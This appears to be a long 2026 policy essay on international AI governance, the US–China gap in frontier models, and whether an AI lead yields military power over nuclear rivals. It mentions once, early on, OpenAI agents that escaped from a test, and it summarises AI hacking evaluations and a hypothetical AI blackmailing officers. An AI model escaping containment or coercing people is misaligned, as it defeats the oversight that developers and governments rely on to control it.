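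The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use matters because a rule that covered only released products would have missed the OpenAI agents, which escaped from a test. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers, and everyone promised to share information about serious incidents.

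Many of these promises are flexible. Companies will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country without such standards. The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents, but they haven't yet agreed to create one. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties.

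The Paris Call also sets no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic did, so the Call covers some of the leading laboratories without their government's signature. Companies can make commitments that Washington refuses to make, but they can also drop those commitments if a competitor outside the agreement begins to overtake them.

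Google did join a later set of voluntary promises. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in December to ten principles for responsible development, after talks that began at a meeting hosted by King Charles III.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. At its close, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that couldn't afford to do this alone.

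Three days earlier, Gill had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He expected countries to use it to build their own safety systems. Because the framework is voluntary, governments can endorse it without asking their parliaments to ratify it, which makes the one-year deadline more realistic. But a country could also ignore the independent overseers whenever it disliked their findings.

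The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. Participants still issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, which asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries to report near misses as well as serious incidents, so that others could learn from them. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

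### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, for much longer than they have discussed frontier AI. They agreed in 2013 to take up the subject in Geneva, under a UN convention that restricts especially inhumane weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

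The Geneva talks began nine years before ChatGPT came out, when AI researchers were celebrating programs that could label photographs. The experts have two years for drafting, which is more than twice Dan Wang's estimate of the American lead over China in AI. If the Geneva talks are typical, frontier AI will be very different by the time governments agree on how to control it.

The weapons talks may not be typical. Armed forces are especially reluctant to give up a weapon their enemies might keep, and the convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN moved faster with its scientific panel, which published its first report less than three years after Guterres convened his advisory body. But governments gave up very little by accepting the panel, since they remain free to ignore it.

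How long an agreement takes seems to depend on how much countries have to give up. Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to make biological weapons might be agreed fairly quickly, because nearly every country has already renounced those weapons. Negotiating a limit on training frontier models would be much more like the Geneva talks, because the United States and China would have to give up something they both regard as militarily valuable.

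A smaller group might reach agreement sooner. Guterres himself said in Bridgetown that the ability to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. Those two countries could agree on a limit without waiting for 190 others, but the others would then have to live with terms chosen to suit those two.

### If the leading power refuses

The United States has less reason than any other country to accept international rules for AI, because it is ahead and can regulate its own companies whenever it wants. Chatham House considers this a basic obstacle to global governance. The UN cannot overrule a powerful member, and its agencies have lost money and influence as the United States has cut its support. Oweke calls it "an extremely uphill task" to persuade Washington and its allies to invest in the UN's role.

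Even willing governments have trouble supervising AI companies. When Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. A UN body would need a lot of money, or the companies' cooperation, to test frontier models independently. Nighat Dad, who has worked with the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

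Supporters of the UN reply that the American government's position can change, and that the United States introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. They add that governments don't have to wait for the review of the panel and the Dialogue, since any member can propose a resolution at any time. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks the UN should leave most regulation to national governments and concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. A country could benefit from that information even if the United States supplied none.

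These replies make a good case for the UN as a place to exchange information, but a weaker one for its ability to control a frontier laboratory whose government refuses to cooperate. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating. The Hugging Face attack and the Australian incident prompted meetings and declarations within months, but no binding agreement. If it would take a much larger disaster to produce one, having the panel and the Dialogue already in place might at least shorten the negotiations afterwards.

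### Using forums to hold back a rival

A country can support global rules mainly because they would restrain other countries. China opposes "unilateral coercive measures", and a global rule against them would weaken the American chip controls that help keep China behind. The United States has done something similar with smaller groups. For example, it joined the Global Partnership on AI largely to counter China.

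Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that a system with many forums would encourage countries that disliked one body's rules to turn to another or create a rival organisation. They thought the United States and China were especially likely to do so, and that each new body could make broader cooperation harder. They therefore thought Britain had been prudent to invite China to Bletchley Park.

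A country can propose a good rule out of self-interest, so it is more useful to ask whether that country would follow the rule too. China wants a global organisation but seems unwilling to open its laboratories to it. The American government wants to lead the world in AI but rejects global governance altogether. Small countries are more consistent, but they have no frontier laboratories and so would give up less.

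### Many bodies instead of one

Carnegie Endowment researchers predicted in March 2024 that a "regime complex" would govern AI, rather than a single institution. A regime complex is a collection of overlapping bodies with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, scientific panels, funds and smaller groups of countries such as the G20.

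The proposed governance system would build a shared understanding of the science, set standards, spread AI's benefits and protect collective security. A body open to everyone might be best for the scientific work, while a few capable countries might have to handle security. Governments could start with voluntary declarations, without waiting for a treaty, and turn some into law later.

By the end of 2026, the prediction by Carnegie's researchers looks right. Governments have used the UN for science and access, summits for promises from companies, and direct talks between Washington and Beijing for incidents. The UN panel is a real attempt at shared science, but no forum has done much for collective security. Carnegie's researchers also foresaw gaps and duplication, and incident reporting already has both. Bengio, Altman, Guterres and the signatories of the Paris Call have all asked for incident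 reporting, but there is still no common system.

Turbov is more optimistic. His research project analysed 1,041 policy documents from about a decade of work by international bodies, including the UN, NATO, ASEAN and the African Union. He found that these bodies were arriving at similar priorities, such as accountable algorithms, data protection and cooperation on security, although he had expected the rivalry between the United States and China to divide the bodies.

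International forums often pursue the same goal in different ways. To make AI decisions open to challenge, ASEAN wants organisations to tell people when AI affects a decision about them. The Asia-Pacific trade group APEC relies more on officials to approve a system before anyone uses it. Turbov thinks countries can accept each other's methods if the results are equivalent, rather than insisting on identical rules. If talks stall in one forum, countries can continue them in another.

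His evidence is good for everyday uses of AI, where most governments want roughly the same things, but it is less relevant to the race. A hospital in Kenya and one in Canada can both explain their AI's decisions without either country losing an advantage over the other. A limit on frontier models would take an advantage away from whichever country was ahead, and agreement about data protection does not make that loss easier to accept.

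### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries that can't build frontier AI alone might still have influence as a group. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Norway and Finland led the effort. The signatories included Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. By 20 November, 32 countries had joined.

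The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make it possible to check that countries were following them, and call governments together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. This is more ambitious than the framework Guterres requested in Bridgetown. But the signatories committed only to supporting the idea, and the companies they want to regulate are mostly in countries that haven't signed.

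A coalition could use access to its markets to pressure those companies. Macron argued in his message to the Bridgetown summit that AI companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. A small country that tried this alone might lose access to the best models. A large group of countries would be harder for a company to abandon, especially if it included the European Union.

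Europe has found it hard to use this power. Chatham House notes that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act because they worried about competitiveness. Other countries have not copied the Act as much as EU lawmakers hoped. Governments that fear falling behind will hesitate to shut out the most useful AI, even if they think its makers are careless.

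The supply chain is another source of pressure. The Netherlands and Japan have both signed the Paris Call, and the Netherlands has also signed the September call. Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that American chip designers depend on and Chinese factories still want. If their governments allowed its sale only to countries that accepted common safety rules, the United States and China would both have something to lose by refusing. Neither declaration mentions such a condition. The Netherlands and Japan also rely on American military protection, so Washington might doubt that they would carry out the threat.

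Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, Libnanews reports in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, and it too works by consensus.

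## How long a lead lasts

The United States has led in frontier models since at least 2023, but it has never kept a given level of capability to itself for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

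A country's lead can therefore last for years even though the advantage from each advance lasts only months. An American company builds a new model, a Chinese company matches it within about a year, and by then American companies have built a better one. A government that wants to use a particular model as leverage in negotiations, or against a rival, has only the months before the rival matches it.

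### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators measure the gap in months by testing a Chinese model and finding when an American model first did equally well. Epoch and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, both use item response theory, a statistical method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, which puts models that took different tests on a single scale.

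In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and included some private tests whose answers developers could not have used to train their models. In one private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public mathematics tests, both models scored at least 96%.

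The eight-month lead meant a large difference in capability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of DeepSeek's model of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

The next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was closer. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released it in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on their own. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored 42% on the private programming test, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, though it was only four months behind in hacking.

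Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. It also had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the network attack.

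People have since cited this result as if it were broader. *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, by Cronin and Lai at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says that AISI estimated China's lag in frontier models at four or five months, down from roughly nine. AISI's published ranges are wider, and they cover only hacking by open-weight models. Both open-weight models it tested in 2026 were Chinese, so the result is relevant to the national gap, but AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

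Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, convinced some people that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model trailed the best American models in cyber tests. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained the ability to run any code, the most dangerous kind of control, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

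### Why the estimates differ

The measured lead depends most on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models on two popular indexes. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming problems, which Chinese laboratories are good at. Epoch's index covers a wider range of abilities and, unlike the other, adjusts for the difficulty of each test.

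Some estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October. Percentages become misleading when both countries' models score near the top of a test. If one model scores 96 and another 93, they are about 3% apart, but the second makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

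A lead in months can also be measured in two ways. The usual measure is how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. The other is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current capabilities. The two differ when the leader has just jumped ahead, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. As of July, the blogger scaling01 put China about five months behind by the first measure. For the second, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release.

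The forward gap is more useful to a government deciding what it can do with a new model, because it measures how long the model will be unmatched. But it is a forecast, and scaling01's ranged from about nine to 14 months.

Public tests also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before selected partners could. In July scaling01 suspected that American laboratories were holding back their best models because of uncertainty about the law. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but if American companies wait longer than Chinese ones between finishing a model and releasing it, the American lead is longer than public tests show.

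A model can also do better on tests than in ordinary work. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought this was probably true of Kimi K3, and estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. Moonshot had tested the model at maximum effort, which usually meant it wrote much more text to reach an answer than American models did in similar tests. Doing that for millions of users would be expensive for a country with few chips.

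The same model can look close to the frontier one month and far behind soon afterwards. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points below Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and two above the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. In December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave its score as 46 or 47, about 11 or 12 points behind the leaders. A finished model doesn't get worse in six weeks, so the scoring had probably changed. The private tests are better evidence than this index, and on them the gap in 2026 was four to eight months.

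Only a few companies hold the American lead. EconoTimes reports that Amazon's new model, Ergo, took 177 days to match Anthropic's Fable 5 on another index, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an earlier American model. In July scaling01 found that Google had fallen behind the Chinese laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index, although it recovered in the autumn. If two or three American companies slowed down at the same time, the national lead could disappear even if China did not speed up.

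### How rivals catch up

Distillation is the most disputed way of catching up. A laboratory can train its model on answers collected from an American model through thousands of fake accounts. It can also have the American model grade its own model's work. In July The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios of the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3 had improved mainly because of its original design.

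Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many months distillation saves. By scaling01's measurements, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but followers also have an easier job because the leader has already shown what is possible, and laboratories can train their models for the abilities a well-known index tests.

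American laboratories and security agencies cracked down on distillation in the summer of 2026, which provided a rough test of whether Chinese laboratories could progress without it. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes that Chinese laboratories then released only small, fast models for more than two months, and that many people concluded they could not progress without copying. 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro a clear counterexample, because Moonshot improved its best model despite the new defences. This is weaker evidence than 佘 suggests, because Kimi K3.1 Pro upgrades a model that came out before the crackdown, and Moonshot could have used answers it had already collected. An entirely new model would be a better test.

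Distillation has limits even without a crackdown. A laboratory cannot query a model that its owner has not released, and Anthropic says that effective distillation takes a minimum amount of compute. Anthropic also worries about Chinese laboratories using American models as research assistants, which helps them even if they never train on the models' answers.

The best American models are closed, so China cannot download them. But when a Chinese laboratory matches an older American model and releases the weights, everyone else can reach that level too, including criminals and governments with no laboratories of their own. The developer cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this "the lawless openly diffused frontier" in *Import AI 465*. Clark thinks defenders have only a short time to prepare before open-weight models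 can do what today's closed ones can.

These models spread quickly because they are cheap. In AISI's tests, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The estimate covers only startups that use open models, so it does not show that most startups use Chinese AI. Anthropic says that big businesses still mostly prefer closed models, and that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If the laboratories keep doing this, this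 way of catching up will become less important for the rest of the world.

Published research helps both the United States and China. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's progress to a new training method and changes to how the model handles long texts, and American laboratories can learn from such ideas as easily as Chinese laboratories can learn from American papers. A good paper saves its readers months of experiments, but they still need enough compute to use the idea, so the country with more chips may benefit more from the same discovery.

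Researchers who change jobs take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Theft of a finished model could erode a lead the most, because a thief who copied its parameters would immediately have an equally capable model. The thief would still need chips to run it and would not automatically know how to build the next one. We can't easily estimate how much job moves or theft have helped China, because a company may not know what a former employee passed on, and a successful thief has no reason to disclose the theft.

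Smuggled and rented chips are easier to measure. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case were worth about a seventh of what Alibaba plans to spend in an average year, though this is only one case and prosecutors still have to prove it. Anthropic also cites reports from the US government and the media that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Renting chips abroad is harder to stop because American export controls do not cover it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

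### Evidence that the gap is widening

People who expect the American lead to grow point first to compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The ratio would halve even if Huawei doubled its output in 2027, as long as Nvidia quadrupled its own.

These percentages compare only two companies and count only new chips, not those already in use. They leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that China buys, smuggles or rents. They also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design, which would make the American advantage larger. Company plans can change, too. Rhodium Group's highest estimate of how many Ascend processors China could make in 2027 is five times its lowest, so a precise figure such as 2% deserves some scepticism.

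Another study cited by Anthropic estimates that with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. This is much smaller than Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, presumably because China's AI industry also uses foreign chips. Dan Wang put the present American advantage at about seven times. If the two figures are comparable, tighter controls would increase the advantage by a little more than half.

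It is unclear how many months that would add. The United States already has several times as much compute as China and is only four to eight months ahead, partly because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

The second reason to expect a growing lead comes from Anthropic, which argues that a compute advantage compounds. A laboratory with more chips can put more AI models to work on research, and those models help build better ones.

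Suppose the United States and China start level, and American AI capability doubles every four months while Chinese capability doubles every six. After a year, American models are eight times as capable as at the start and Chinese models four times. The American models reached the fourfold mark after eight months, so China is four months behind. After a second year at the same rates, it would be eight months behind. If better AI also shortened the American doubling time, the gap would grow faster.

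This assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese laboratories progress mostly by copying, a faster leader gives them more to copy, and the gap in months might stay the same. The record so far is closer to this second case. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, and by mid-2026 Chinese laboratories were no further behind. But AI has only recently begun to do much of the research, so the next few years may be different.

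Compounding can help the follower too. In July, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Researchers need such code every time they try a new design. A Chinese laboratory short of chips could use a model like this to get more computing from each chip, although an American laboratory could do the same across more chips.

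The trends in Epoch's index favour the United States more clearly. By scaling01's calculation, Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview. Z.ai was gaining 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. If those rates continued, the Chinese laboratories would never catch Anthropic. Each rate depends on a few releases, so one very good or very bad model could change the order.

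News from late 2026 also suggests that the gap may be widening. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and software, and the crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes reported the next day that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027. Moonshot might take a year or more between releases, up from six months. These are forecasts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only a month earlier. But less frequent releases would let the gap grow for longer before each new Chinese model narrowed it.

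### How much a month is worth

A six-month lead is a bigger advantage when AI is improving quickly. If capability doubles every *D* months, a country that is *L* months ahead has models 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival's. The table shows the leader's advantage at three rates of improvement.

| Length of lead | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
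|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 16 times | 4 times |

Suppose a country needed models four times as capable as its rival's to gain an important advantage. It would need a lead of six months if capability doubled every three months, a year if it doubled every six, and two years if it doubled every twelve. The current American lead would be enough only if capability doubled every three months.

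Evaluators often measure a model's capability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this time was doubling every eight months for hacking tasks, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Both figures are for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

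Given these doubling times, the gap in hacking that AISI estimated has narrowed in months but widened slightly in ability, which is what thezvi means by writing that "the months are denser now". The middle of AISI's range fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. With a doubling time of eight months, the best closed models in 2025 could complete tasks twice as long as the best open-weight models could. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed models in 2026 could complete tasks about 2.3 times as long.

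That conclusion holds only if progress sped up between the two years. AISI's later estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so hacking ability may already have been doubling every 4.7 months in 2025. In that case, the leader's advantage fell from about 3.3 times to 2.3 times, and the gap did narrow.

Epoch AI's figures for general ability are also hard to convert from points to months, because models improve in jumps. It found that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, with a gap of eight points on its index. But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about seven points, which suggests that the gap in general ability grew slightly while the gap in hacking was shrinking.

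Some differences between models matter only at a threshold, so a model that can complete tasks four times as long does not make a country four times as powerful. Even a small difference in test scores could be important if only one country's model can break into a well-defended network, but a large difference might matter much less if both can.

### What would show that the lead is growing or shrinking

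The clearest test in the coming months will be when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview. Based on the overall Chinese trend, scaling01 expected this to happen between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. An earlier match would mean China was catching up faster than its record suggested, while a later one would support forecasts of a growing lead. CAISI and AISI would have to confirm the result with private tests, because a laboratory's own figures could make the gap look months shorter than it is.

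The next entirely new models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek will show how much distillation mattered. If they are as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 was, despite the new defences, Chinese laboratories can do more by themselves than Anthropic believes. If they arrive late and perform worse, reduced distillation is a likely reason, though a shortage of chips would have the same effect. Evaluators could distinguish between these causes by checking whether laboratories that rent plenty of chips abroad keep up better than those that cannot.

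Growth in the lead has to be measured in capability as well as in months, because if AI progress doubled in speed, a six-month lead would put American models much further ahead than it does now. If Huawei's output does fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027 and Chinese models stay about six months behind, then compute matters less to the length of a lead than supporters of export controls think.

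## Whether a lead gives power over rivals

A country months ahead in AI gains power over its rivals only if it can turn its better models into an advantage they cannot counter before they catch up. This is hardest when the rival is a nuclear power like China, Russia or the United States, which could destroy an enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield.

### Two conditions for a decisive advantage

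For Katzke and Futerman, a decisive advantage takes both a sudden military jump and a way to defeat nuclear retaliation.

Whether the jump is sudden enough depends on how fast a country can build things as well as how good its models are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's AI designs a weapon that takes two years to build. A rival gets equally good AI eight months later and needs another year to build a countermeasure. The countermeasure is ready after 20 months, four months before the weapon, so the lead is useless. Now suppose AI makes building four times as fast in both countries. With the same eight-month lead, the weapon is ready after six months and the countermeasure after 11. The rival has no defence for five months, which could be decisive.

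James Fearon, the political scientist who described the commitment problem, doubts that AI will speed up building so much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Perry World House produced with RAND, he argues that AI might produce a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to set up the factories and reorganise the armed forces. That takes thousands of small decisions by people with different information and conflicting aims. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do most of this work, so the two disagree about industry at least as much as about AI.

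### Finding submarines, stopping missiles and hacking command systems

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. The largest nuclear powers protect their weapons by dividing them among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists ways AI might end this protection. It might reveal every submarine, find every mobile missile launcher, or produce a missile defence that nothing gets through. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute adds a "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

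Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat all of these. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole attack. A single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Suppose the attacker had 50 targets and an independent 99% chance of destroying each. It would have only about a 60% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.98% chance with each target.

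The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can deploy decoys, or move its submarines to places such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships can't hunt them. It can make some choices by tossing a coin, which even a superintelligence could not predict without information it cannot get.

Missile defence has to stop nearly every incoming weapon, and the attacker chooses which weapons to send. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects to track. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could also bypass missile defence by smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. He points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields, and he doubts that AI would detect every such attempt.

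A cyberattack is more worrying because one flaw in a command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from outside networks more rigorously and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. A disabled command system would also recover eventually, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, although he thinks that if this happened, nuclear weapons might not be among our five biggest problems.

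Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for superweapons that nobody has yet imagined. Fearon replies that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make no sense, because we couldn't trust even our own government with it. That is a good objection to racing, but it does not make an unimagined weapon less likely.

His best argument is that a leader considering a first strike would need to be nearly certain that it would work, and AI could not provide that certainty about something so complicated that nobody has ever tried it. This makes a deliberate attack unlikely even if AI greatly improves its chances of success.

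The countermeasures have dangers of their own. Fearon accepts that states might programme missiles to need no further instructions after launch, and that restoring a secure second strike could mean a costly arms race. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. A lead in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without giving the leading country any way to win one.

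### Power that stops short of nuclear war

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue its adversaries while their nuclear weapons still worked. Subnuclear dominance is much easier to imagine.

The value of a lead depends on the opponent. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not persuaded North Korea to disarm. Fearon therefore doubts that even enormous economic growth from AI would help a country conquer a nuclear power.

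He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. An American lead in AI would therefore help less in a crisis over the survival of the Chinese government than in a dispute over something less important to China.

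Better technology can matter more in smaller conflicts. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI could help a country seize or defend limited territory. Fearon suggests that in a Chinese attack on Taiwan, AI-guided targeting might help whichever side had it first. He also concedes that a country might gain a great deal, at least briefly, if it could disable an enemy's military networks while keeping its own secure. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have the most to fear.

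### Spreading AI through the economy and armed forces

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe offer a different reason to doubt that being first matters most. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, like the steam engine or electricity. In *Engines of Power* (2021), they use the history of electricity to argue that such technologies change warfare broadly but slowly, and that they most benefit armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

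Ding makes a similar case about economic power. In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, he argued that countries rise by adapting a general-purpose technology to many industries, rather than by pioneering a few leading industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, as the traditional view holds. If he is right, a country that puts all its effort into building the best model could lose to one that trains more people to use the second best.

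This doesn't necessarily favour China, despite its ambitious adoption targets. ChinaTalk summarises a 2023 paper in which Ding found China much weaker at spreading technology than people usually assume. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* also describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon" and proposes a national strategy to help the United States win it.

Anthropic expects military AI to spread much faster than electricity did. It argues that a government could field a new ability in targeting, hacking or controlling drone swarms "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for software running on drones an army already has, but less so for new drones, which have to be manufactured, or new tactics, which soldiers have to learn. Ding and Dafoe's argument is also about technologies that people had to work out how to use, whereas sufficiently advanced AI might do some of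 that work itself.

Hacking is the clearest exception to the diffusion argument because it needs no factories, so it is where being first is most likely to give a country power.

### What Claude Mythos Preview gave the United States

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model provided a test of whether a lead gives power over rivals. According to Just Security, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute judged its hacking abilities a "step up" from those of other frontier models. Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) put the number of flaws it could find at more than 10,000.

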